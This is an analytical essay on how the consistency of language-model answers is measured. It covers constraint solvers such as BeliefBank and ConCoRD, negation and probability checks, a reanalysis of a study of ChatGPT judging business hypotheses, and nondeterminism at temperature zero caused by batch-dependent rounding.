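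Mitchell and colleagues also tried ConCoRD on groups of related questions about pictures, such as what colour a horse is and whether it is brown. People had checked these questions, and BeliefBank's rules played no part in the answers. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. The share of groups in which every answer was right rose by about 5 and 6 points respectively. So making answers fit together can improve accuracy on independent labels, but the gains were smaller than the 16 points of F1 that the solver added on BeliefBank, though the two measures are not strictly comparable.

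The BeliefBank group reported no such improvement in *Language Models with Rationality*. They applied the same consistency measure to three existing multiple-choice question sets with their own answer keys. For every possible answer, an 11-billion-parameter model generated reasons why the answer might be true, then reasons for those reasons, and labeled each one true or false. The system added the negation of each statement and a rule that exactly one of each pair should be true. A solver then flipped labels to remove conflicts.

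| Question set | Questions | Consistency, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points. The system answered about two more questions correctly in the first set, five more in the second and two fewer in the third. The researchers fairly describe this as better consistency without harm to accuracy, and they value the explanations that the networks of beliefs provide. But anyone who saw only the consistency scores would have expected the answers to improve.

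The independent answer keys may not fully explain the flat accuracy. The model also supplied its own rules, and some were bad. For example, it derived that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour from "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement". Accuracy also depends on which answer is selected, and each network had more than 350 nodes on average, so many background beliefs could have improved without affecting the result.

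The solver can also make a correct answer wrong by changing it to fit false beliefs in which the model has high confidence. When asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, the model at first correctly ruled out river deltas. But it also assigned high confidence to the statements that river deltas are reservoirs and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed its answer. In 50 wrong answers that the group examined by hand, about 30% involved false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct.

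They also ran something close to the held-out-rules test, hiding one type of rule at a time from the solver and then scoring the result on all the rules. Consistency on a development set fell from 96.1% to 90.4% without the rules about negations, and to 93.8% without the model's own generated rules. So a good part of the consistency gain comes from letting the solver see the rules used for scoring. The test probably understates this effect, since the score still includes the rules the solver did see.

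### What a system can score without knowing anything

A system that answers "no" to every question never triggers a BeliefBank rule. Its F1 is zero, and its inconsistency, τ, is undefined because it is zero violations divided by zero applicable rules. The system doesn't break the backward rules either, although Kassner and colleagues added them to discourage this solution, because it also answers "no" when asked whether something has a tail. Those rules only penalize answering "no" to whether something is a dog or a cat while answering "yes" to whether it has a tail. The penalty for overriding the model's "yes" answers is what keeps the solver from answering "no" to everything.

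A system that answers "yes" to everything satisfies all 1,836 implications and breaks all 776 exclusion rules, for a consistency of 1,836/2,612, or about 70%. That is uncomfortably close to the raw model's 72.5%, but it is only an illustration based on the list of rules. The real score applies the rules to particular animals and plants.

However, the raw model said yes to only about 18% of the statements, so it was not simply agreeing with everything. A system that says yes at random with probability p satisfies an applicable implication with probability p and an applicable exclusion rule with probability 1 − p, so its expected consistency on the same list is about 0.70p + 0.30(1 − p). At p = 0.18 that is 37%, so the raw model's answers were far more consistent than chance.

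| System | Consistency | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "No" to everything | undefined | 0% |
| "Yes" to everything | about 70% | about 18% |
| "Yes" to a random 18% of statements | about 37% | about 13% |
| Macaw after ordinary retraining by Calanzone and colleagues | 72% | 3% |
| Raw Macaw in the BeliefBank study | 72.5% | 69.3% |

The last two rows come from real experiments, with somewhat different versions of the rules and questions.

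Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, propose a correction for rules that are easy to satisfy by luck. They first calculate the probability that a rule holds, given the probabilities a model assigns to the statements in it. They then compare this with a baseline in which every statement has a 50% chance of being true. Three of the four ways of answering "is it a dog?" and "does it have a tail?" satisfy the rule that dogs have tails, so the baseline is 0.75. The corrected score is

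ρ = (probability that the rule holds − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

ρ is 0 at the baseline and 1 if the rule is certain to hold. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "tail" 0.6, and the two are treated as independent, the rule fails with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and holds with probability 0.64. This is below the baseline, so ρ is negative, at −0.44.

On BeliefBank's list, the system that always says yes would get ρ = 1 on each implication and −3 on each exclusion rule, for an average of about −0.19. That seems to describe the system much better than 70% does. But the system that always says no would get a perfect 1, because it satisfies every rule without triggering any. Li, Gupta and colleagues' conditional measure, which BeliefBank adapted, leaves out these empty successes but not the successes expected by chance, while ρ does the reverse.

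Richardson and colleagues report that current pre-trained models (before any training to follow instructions) do poorly on their tests of negation, mutual exclusion and consistency. On some constraints, larger models did worse than smaller ones.

### Training on the rules

Calanzone and colleagues train the model to follow the rules instead of running a solver afterwards. Their method minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that each rule holds, which raises that probability. Their example is the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. If the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of p and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of q, the rule holds with probability 1 − p(1 − q).

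The model can increase this value by becoming less accurate. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the rule holds with probability 0.55. Raising q to 0.9 increases this to 0.91, but so does lowering p to 0.18, which means the model assigns a low probability to the true statement that daffodils are flowers. Calanzone and colleagues recognise that the method can harm accuracy this way. Where they know that the condition is true, they add it to the rule, so that only "flower, and mortal" counts as a success. This change also lowers Richardson and colleagues' baseline from 0.75 to 0.25.

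In 2024, researchers trained Macaw-Large on BeliefBank's rules and labelled facts about seven entities, then tested it on the other 85. F1 rose from 81% to 96% and consistency from 83% to 99%, while ConCoRD scored 91% on both measures in the same comparison. The test entities were new to the model, but the rules were part of its training and had also helped to produce the test labels, so a network that learned the rules well would give answers close to those labels for that reason alone. The result shows that the network can apply learned rules to new animals and plants, but not whether it would become more consistent under rules it had not learned.

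They also compared their method with ordinary training on labelled facts, without rules. With 10% of the labelled facts, ordinary training gave an F1 of 91% and a consistency of 90%, against 89% and 93% for their method. With 75%, it gave 97% and 98%, against 95% and 98%. Ordinary training can therefore produce almost perfect consistency without using the rules. This is unsurprising because the correct answers satisfy the rules, and a system that gets nearly all of them right will have few violations.

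In 2025, Calanzone and colleagues extended the method to Llama 2 and to more kinds of constraint. They trained models on some kinds and evaluated them on others, which comes closer to testing held-out rules. They reported improvements over several baselines and better generalisation to unseen datasets.

### Asking about the negation

BeliefBank's scoring counts a "no" as belief in the opposite statement, but its questions don't test that statement directly. It would therefore miss a model that accepts both a statement and its negation. Calanzone and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Asking about negations also exposes the two simplest systems that answer without any knowledge, one that always says yes and one that always says no, because each contradicts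 itself on every pair.

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) describes two other useful checks. One uses contrapositives. For example, if being a dog implies having a tail, then having no tail implies not being a dog. The other checks that a model treats logically unrelated statements as independent. BeliefBank's score has no equivalent of this second check, so it would not penalise a system for treating unrelated statements as connected.

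*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) extended the negation test to probabilities. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and so should those of a complete set of mutually exclusive labels. These requirements follow from the laws of probability, so they have no exceptions, unlike "dogs have tails", and checking them needs no answer key. The researchers also made no repairs, so the system could not adjust its answers to the test.

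They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, such as "supports", "contradicts" and "neither" for a pair of sentences. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied, and they also asked the model to choose among the three. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the likelihood that its first token was "yes" or "no" and from figures it wrote out.

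| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Same verdict on a statement and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 32 of 480 pairs |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 200 of 480 pairs |
| Qwen, written out | 0.122 | 57 of 480 pairs |

In 196 of the 200 pairs, Qwen's first-token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out, they leaned slightly towards "yes" for both. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but the same model can err in either direction depending on how the researcher reads its answer. It is therefore hard to say that either method reveals the model's real degree of belief.

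Jev's violations were small, but variation between its answers to identical requests doesn't fully explain them. That variation alone would have produced an average distance of only about 0.013. Jev did worse with three possibilities than with two. Its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Since exactly one label applies to each item, the average probability for a single label should be one third, but Jev's was 0.38. Li and colleagues could therefore tell without an answer key that Jev's probabilities for single labels were too high overall.

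The researchers are cautious about generalizing this result. They ran Qwen without its step-by-step reasoning, tested no other language model, and cite a separate study in which GPT-5 passed the negation test almost perfectly. A system that gives every single label a probability of 1/3, and every negation or pair of labels 2/3, also passes all their checks while providing no information about any item. So they compared the answers with reference labels as well. Jev's most probable label was right on 63.8% of the items, and Qwen's first-token choice on 56.3%.

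## Ten identical true-or-false questions, a year apart

ChatGPT's answers can vary from one run to the next, unlike those of the Macaw model in BeliefBank. To measure this variation, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research was true or false, ten times in mid-2024 and ten times in mid-2025. They concluded that it was too inaccurate and too inconsistent for critical tasks, but their figures support the claim of inaccuracy much better than the claim of inconsistency.

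The hypotheses came from 127 open-access articles published since 2021 in nine marketing and management journals. Each hypothesis predicted a causal relationship, for example that a certain kind of advertising increases spending. The right answer was "true" if the article reported a statistically significant result supporting the hypothesis, and "false" otherwise. The model was GPT-3.5 in the first round and GPT-5 mini in the second.

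Cicek and colleagues do not report the wording of the prompt, the temperature, or whether each repetition began a new conversation. The last detail matters because a model with its earlier answers in context may repeat them, or may treat the repeated question as a sign that they were wrong.

### Right every time, wrong every time

| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
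| Hypotheses judged correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses judged wrongly all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| "Consistency", as reported | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

The row for mixed answers is 100% minus the two rows above it. The study gives no formula for its consistency figures, but they equal the sum of those two rows (66.3 + 13.9 = 80.2 for 2024, and 72.9 + 13.9 = 86.8 for 2025), so they are unanimity rates.

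GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times on about 87% of the hypotheses. It was right all ten times on 72.9%, compared with about 11% for a purely variable system of the same accuracy, so it was much closer to a fixed system. The hypotheses it got wrong every time account for 13.9 of its 20 percentage points of error, or about 70%. For GPT-3.5, the share was about 59%.

Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. The published percentages allow a rough check of this advice. When GPT-5 mini's ten answers disagreed, they were right only about half the time, so disagreement was a useful warning. When all ten agreed, they were right 84% of the time, little better than the 80% a manager could expect from asking once. Taking the majority answer would not have helped much either. On 17.9% of the hypotheses, at most three of the ten answers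 were right, so a majority vote could have been correct on at most 82.1%.

The researchers also compared accuracy across the ten rounds, which ranged from 75% to 78% in 2024 and from 78% to 81% in 2025. The differences between rounds were statistically significant in 2024 (p = 0.002) but not, by the usual threshold, in 2025 (p = 0.086). The researchers present this as evidence of inconsistency, but the test only shows whether some rounds were more accurate than others. A model could change its answer to many hypotheses between rounds and still have the same accuracy in each. If the repeats were independent, the rounds should differ only by chance, so the 2024 result may be a fluke, or the set-up may have changed between rounds.

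### How 73% became the consistency figure

Washington State University, the lead author's university, wrote in its press release *AI gets a D* that ChatGPT "consistently estimated only 73% of the statements accurately". This is correct if read carefully, since GPT-5 mini judged 72.9% of the hypotheses correctly every time. The share that received identical answers all ten times, whether right or wrong, was 86.8%. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*, misreported this share as only 73%, and SciTechDaily likewise wrote that the program produced consistent results in about 73% of cases.

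Cicek and colleagues blur the distinction between consistency and accuracy. In their abstract, they call consistency "poor" on the grounds that over a quarter of the cases had at least one wrong answer. In 2025 that was about 195 hypotheses. GPT-5 mini gave the same wrong answer all ten times on about 100 of them, so it was wrong but perfectly consistent. Its answers were mixed on only the other 95 or so.

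Cicek told the university that in several cases ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Such cases can't have been common, given that only 9.2% of the hypotheses in 2025 had between four and nine right answers. HealthDay presented the study as a warning about scientific and medical information, although every hypothesis came from a business journal.

### Sixty percent above what?

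Random guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right, so Cicek and colleagues argue that 80% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Adjusting for chance "based on Cohen's Kappa", they put the model's "effective accuracy" at about 60%.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two sets of labels, here the model's answers and the answer key. It is defined as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ),

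where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With Pₒ = 0.80 and Pₑ = 0.50, κ is 0.60. But Pₑ is not automatically 0.50 when there are two possible answers. It depends on how often each label occurs in each set. If 90% of the key is "true" and a model answers "true" 90% of the time at random, the two will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions.

With two labels, Pₑ is exactly 0.50 only if the key or the model's answers are evenly split. The formula then reduces to 2Pₒ − 1, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) lists as a separate statistic called prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. The 60% appears to be this statistic. The same formula gives 53% for GPT-3.5, so the university's statement that the result was 60% better than chance "in both years" is wrong even by this measure.

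Neither the key nor the answers can have been evenly split. Cicek and colleagues don't say how many of the 719 hypotheses were supported, but two of their figures set a minimum. The calculation that follows is not in the study, and it assumes that 16.4% is GPT-5 mini's average accuracy on the unsupported hypotheses. If s is the share that were supported, and a is the model's accuracy on those, then

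0.80 = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.164.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a is at most 1. Setting a to 1 gives the smallest possible s, (0.80 − 0.164) ÷ (1 − 0.164) = 0.761, so at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported.

A program that answered "true" to every question would therefore have been at least 76% accurate. Its unanimity rate would have been 100%, and it would have been right all ten times on at least 76% of the hypotheses, compared with 72.9% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-3.5, with 76.5% accuracy, could at best have roughly matched this program.

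Kappa for GPT-5 mini follows from the same figures. In the most favourable case, all its errors were "true" answers to unsupported hypotheses, so it answered "true" 76.1% + 20% = 96.1% of the time. Then

Pₑ = 0.761 × 0.961 + 0.239 × 0.039 = 0.740,

κ = (0.800 − 0.740) ÷ (1 − 0.740) = 0.23.

If more than 76.1% of the hypotheses were supported, the model does worse:

| Share of hypotheses supported | Accuracy of always answering "true" | GPT-5 mini's accuracy on supported hypotheses | κ |
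|---|---|---|---|
| 76.1% (minimum) | 76.1% | 100% | 0.23 |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 0.16 |
| 85% | 85% | 91% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 0.03 |

The first row is slightly too generous. It holds only if GPT-5 mini judged every supported hypothesis correctly all ten times, but the model did that for only 72.9% of the whole set. So 0.23 is an upper limit, and the corresponding limit for GPT-3.5 is 0.13. If more than 80% of the hypotheses were supported, GPT-5 mini was less accurate than the program that always answers "true". A table with four counts for each year (supported and unsupported hypotheses, "true" and "false" answers) would show which row is right.

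One could object that kappa behaves oddly when one label dominates. Shankar and Bangdiwala give the example of two raters who both say "yes" in 90 of 100 cases and disagree on the other ten, which gives a kappa of −0.05. Shankar and Bangdiwala treat such results as a paradox and recommend the B-statistic instead, which would be 0.895 for those raters.

A measure that gives a high score for answering "true" every time is no use for testing whether ChatGPT can tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. In the most favourable case, the B-statistic is 0.78 for GPT-5 mini and 0.76 for the program that always answers "true". The 2Pₒ − 1 formula gives them 0.60 and 0.52. Kappa gives the program zero, which seems right because its answers don't depend on the hypotheses, though a negative kappa does seem harsh for two doctors who classify the same patients.

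This point doesn't depend on kappa or any estimate of s. On a test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses, GPT-5 mini would score at most about 58%, the average of 16.4% on the unsupported ones and a perfect 100% on the supported ones. Always answering "true" would score 50%. The 60% figure, which Cicek and colleagues grade as "barely" a D, is therefore too high.

### Agreeable, or playing the odds?

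Cicek and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on unsupported hypotheses to a predisposition in ChatGPT to confirm what users put to it. This is plausible, and other research has found something similar. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed preprint authors and had 26 models propose hypotheses for research puzzles taken from those authors' papers. The human authors predicted the absence of an expected effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model predicted this far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had made such a prediction, none of the models did. Models used as judges rated almost every idea as acceptable, while human experts were harsh on the weak ones.

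Agreeableness towards the user is only one possible cause. Bao and colleagues point out that scientists publish positive findings much more readily than null ones, so models learn from a skewed literature. They also considered whether training models to please people was responsible, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

A strong lean towards "true" may have been sensible for the business hypotheses. At least three quarters of them were supported, so a model with no information beyond how journals work would do best by answering "true" every time. A model that was flattering the user would get the same scores. The negation test that Calanzone and colleagues used on Llama 2 could help to distinguish the two. A model that accepts both "emotional advertising increases purchase intent" and "emotional advertising does not increase purchase intent"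 is agreeing with whatever it reads, but if it accepts only the first, its answers may reflect information about advertising, or at least about what gets published.

ChatGPT's lean towards "true" also undermines the study's most ambitious conclusion, that ChatGPT can follow simple causal chains but struggles with conditional reasoning. Cicek and colleagues drew this conclusion from its scores on three types of hypothesis. A main-effect hypothesis predicts that one thing affects another, a mediation hypothesis that it does so through something in between, and a moderation hypothesis that the effect depends on a third factor. ChatGPT averaged 8.17 right answers out of ten on main effects, 9.29 on mediation and 7.35 on moderation.

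But a program that always answers "true" would also score highest on whichever type of hypothesis was most often supported in the journals. If 93% of the published mediation hypotheses and 74% of the moderation hypotheses were supported, the program would produce almost the same gap without any reasoning. Cicek and colleagues do not report these percentages.

Some independent evidence suggests that conditional effects are hard for models. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4, standing in for human participants, reproduced 73–81% of published main effects but only 46–63% of interaction effects, which are how moderation is tested statistically. GPT-4 also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none. These results make the reasoning explanation more plausible, but they don't show that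 it accounts for ChatGPT's scores, because simulating participants differs considerably from judging a hypothesis.

### What counts as the right answer

The answer key records whether an article found support for a hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis is true. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five, and the key will then mark "true" as wrong. A significant result can also be due to chance. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify that every supported hypothesis is true and every unsupported one false.

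Business research has a particular problem with null results, which tend to disappear before publication. *Questionable research practices among researchers in the most research-productive management programs* (Kepes, Keener and colleagues, 2022) compared dissertations from ten leading programs with the journal articles based on them. Researchers tended to leave unsupported hypotheses out of the articles. They also appeared to add new hypotheses after seeing the results, especially in prestigious journals. Some hypotheses went from unsupported in the dissertation to supported in the article, a shift associated with changes to the sample or the control variables.

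*We Need to Talk about Mechanical Turk* (2022) found widespread publication bias and p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result) in 22,989 published hypothesis tests from online experiments in business and economics. The pattern goes back decades, since the share of null results in leading marketing journals fell by half between the 1970s and the 1980s, according to *Are Null Results Becoming an Endangered Species in Marketing?* The drops were marked at the *Journal of Marketing* and the *Journal of Marketing Research*, and Cicek and colleagues drew hypotheses from both journals.

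This helps explain why so much of the key is "true", and it means that errors in the key could raise or lower the accuracy score. ChatGPT is wrongly marked correct when it answers "true" about an effect that a journal reported but that doesn't exist, and wrongly marked incorrect when it answers "true" about a real effect that a small study missed. Nobody knows which happened more often. In a footnote, Cicek and colleagues add that classroom exercises with definite answers produced similar error rates, but they give no numbers. Errors in the key don't affect the unanimity rates, which are calculated without it.

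A "D" is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people do at the same task. Marketing professors might or might not score much better than 80%.

### Two small models

Washington State University says the tests used the free versions of ChatGPT, which many people use. But on 18 July 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), the company replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT with a stronger small model for free users and most paying ones.

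Performance on this kind of task can depend heavily on the choice of model. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and 119 human experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.87 for the experts, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This is only one experiment, but testing GPT-3.5 alone would have suggested that language models could not do the task at all.

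GPT-5 mini was not the strongest model available in 2025 either. Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025) reported at the launch on 7 August that free users would get the full GPT-5 up to a limit, after which ChatGPT would switch them to the mini version. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* gives the limit as ten messages every five hours. The second round needed 7,190 answers, and if the researchers collected them through the free website, some may have come from the full GPT-5. A change of model partway through ten repetitions would look like inconsistency in one model. Cicek and colleagues do not say whether they used the website or OpenAI's developer interface, which lets users request a model by name.

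Both models are now out of date. OpenAI's *Model release notes* show that GPT-5.4 mini reached free users on 18 March 2026, the day after Petrova's article appeared. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5 mini* marks the August 2025 version as deprecated.

The model changed between rounds, so the study compares two models and cannot show drift in one. The gain of 3.5 percentage points was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats the 719 hypotheses as independent, when each article supplied nearly six on average. Some of the gain may also reflect memorization, since the articles were freely available online and the newer model is more likely to have been trained on them.

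Scores on individual hypotheses correlated strongly between the two years, at 0.77. Cicek and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's reasoning has "remained largely unchanged". But two models that reasoned differently would also get the same hypotheses right and wrong if both tended to answer "true".

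## Repeated runs with sampling randomness switched off

Cicek and colleagues did not report a temperature, so random sampling may explain some or all of ChatGPT's mixed answers. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same question should in theory get the same answer every time. Hosted models still vary at this setting, and the share of questions with conflicting answers has ranged from under 1% to over 90% in tests.

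### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. The sum therefore depends on the order in which the numbers are added. A language model computes the score of each token from a huge number of sums like this, often in a 16-bit format called BF16 that keeps only two or three significant digits.

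This causes problems only because the order can change. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejected the common explanation that it changes because a graphics processor's many cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time, even though the cores work in parallel.

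According to the Lab, the main cause is that batch size varies. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number in each batch depends on traffic. To avoid leaving cores idle, the routines that do the arithmetic may split long sums into blocks differently for small batches than for large ones. A change in traffic can therefore change the order of addition, and so change the scores for an identically worded question. Other people's use of the service can affect the answer even though no text passes between requests.

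The Lab illustrates the explanation it rejects with a sentence that appears in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025). Their experiments fit the Lab's own explanation at least as well, because they varied the batch size along with the type and number of processors. They also observed a rounding error changing an answer. At one point, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the program chose "have", and the model continued from a different text.

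Yuan and colleagues tested four models under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, always choosing the most likely token. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Because the set has only 30 problems, this is equivalent to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. For the two models that don't reason at length, it was below 2 points on both sets. A long chain of reasoning contains more near-ties between tokens, and more text follows each one, so a different choice of token has more room to change the rest of the output.

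Greater numerical precision largely solved the problem. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, the standard deviation on AIME'24 fell to nearly zero for all four models.

### Eighty accounts of Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so replies that differ in wording do not necessarily make different claims.

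The Lab then replaced the routines for the three operations that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, a rescaling step, and attention, which combines information from different parts of the text. The new routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, the usual method chooses the number of blocks based on the load and divides the items evenly, for example 1,000 items into four blocks of 250. The Lab fixed the block size, so 1,000 items always make three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 replies were identical.

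The fix makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the Lab's first version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work and reported an average slowdown of about 34%. Companies that serve millions of users therefore have a financial reason to tolerate some variation. The guarantee holds only while the hardware and software stay the same.

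### Ten runs with a fixed seed

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured the effect before this explanation appeared, in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, are now well out of date.

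Their main measure, the total agreement rate, is a unanimity rate. They calculated it once for the raw text, where a single different character counts as disagreement, and once for the answer extracted from the text. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" agree only on the second version. They also report the share of questions that a model got right at least once in ten runs, and the share it got right every time. These are some of the results when the prompt included a few solved examples:

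| Model and task | Median accuracy | Right at least once | Right every time | Same answer every time | Same text every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, following directions | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accounting | 50.9% | 52.5% | 48.9% | 91.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o, accounting | 74.5% | 89.0% | 57.8% | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 69.0% | 88.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
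| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 31.5% | 75.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

On the accounting questions, GPT-4o was far more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but far less consistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs on about 42% of questions, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o, so most of its advantage in consistency came from repeating wrong answers. These percentages are the share of questions that got the same answer every time minus the share that got the right answer every time.

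Reply length probably also contributed. Atil and colleagues found that, across models and tasks, longer outputs tended to agree less between runs, in both wording and extracted answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accounting replies were identical, character for character, on three quarters of the questions, which suggests that they were short.

The study's most quoted finding is that accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs. Small test sets account for part of this. The mathematics test has 100 questions, and GPT-4o got 44 of them right in some runs and wrong in others. If each of those were an independent coin toss, the best and worst of ten runs would typically differ by about 10 points. The abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70%, but this compares the two "right" columns in the table rather than the scores of actual runs.

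Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Atil and colleagues used a program with many hand-written rules to extract the answers, and it could have counted a change in format as a change in answer.

They could only speculate about the cause, but their evidence fits the batch explanation well. When they ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, its output did not vary. A version of GPT-3.5 that they trained further on the tasks was also more stable than the standard one, perhaps because no other customers were using it.

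### When the answer is a single letter

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, repeated multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They never used a temperature of zero, so their results include ordinary sampling randomness. They removed the effect of long replies by asking for the answer letter first and stopping the model after three tokens in most of their experiments.

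A model was counted as "sure" of a question if at least nine of its ten answers matched. At the lowest temperature on a general-knowledge test, models with up to 8 billion parameters were typically sure of 50 to 80% of the questions, and three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters were sure of 96 to 99%.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions it was "sure" of | Accuracy on those |
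|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 86% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 48.5% | 74% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 83% |

At a higher temperature, the smaller Llama gave consistent answers to fewer questions, but those answers were more often right. This makes sense, because at a high temperature a model will repeat an answer nine times only if it gives that answer a very high probability. Repetition at temperature 1.0 is therefore a better sign of a correct answer than repetition at 0.3. Temperature makes hardly any difference for the larger Llama, which repeats almost all its answers, including the wrong ones.

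The small models' average accuracy varied by well under one percentage point between runs, even when many individual answers changed, because the changes largely cancelled out.

Pinhanez and colleagues claim too much when they equate nine matching answers out of ten with a 99% chance of giving that answer. A model that gives its usual answer only 80% of the time would match on at least nine of ten runs about 38% of the time, and one at 90% would do so about 74% of the time. At every temperature, their table also lists identical figures for two IBM Granite models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, which looks like a copying error. The difference between small and medium models is too large for either problem to explain.

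In the study by Atil and colleagues, an older Llama of the same size as the larger Llama here gave ten matching answers on only 25% of the mathematics questions at temperature zero, far below the larger Llama's 94% at temperature 1.0. The comparison is rough because the questions and thresholds differ, but it suggests that the length of the reply can matter more than the temperature.

### Counting distinct replies

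*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, January 2026) reports newer measurements, from runs in May and June 2025. "Drift" here means variation between runs of the same prompt, not change over time. Nicholson sent each open-ended prompt, such as a request for advice on starting a vegetable garden, 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct replies by the number of runs. At temperature zero, this ratio averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI hosts, and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on a local processor. At temperature 0.7, it averaged 0.99 for both.

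The first figure does not imply, as Nicholson says it does, that GPT-4o mini gives a different output about a quarter of the time. A model that always gave the same reply would score 1/30 or 1/20, not zero. The score also depends heavily on the number of runs. In the Feynman experiment it would be 80/1,000, or 0.08, slightly lower than the local Llama's, even though two replies picked at random would have differed at least 92% of the time, since no reply appeared more than 78 times in 1,000. Measuring pairwise agreement would have avoided this problem.

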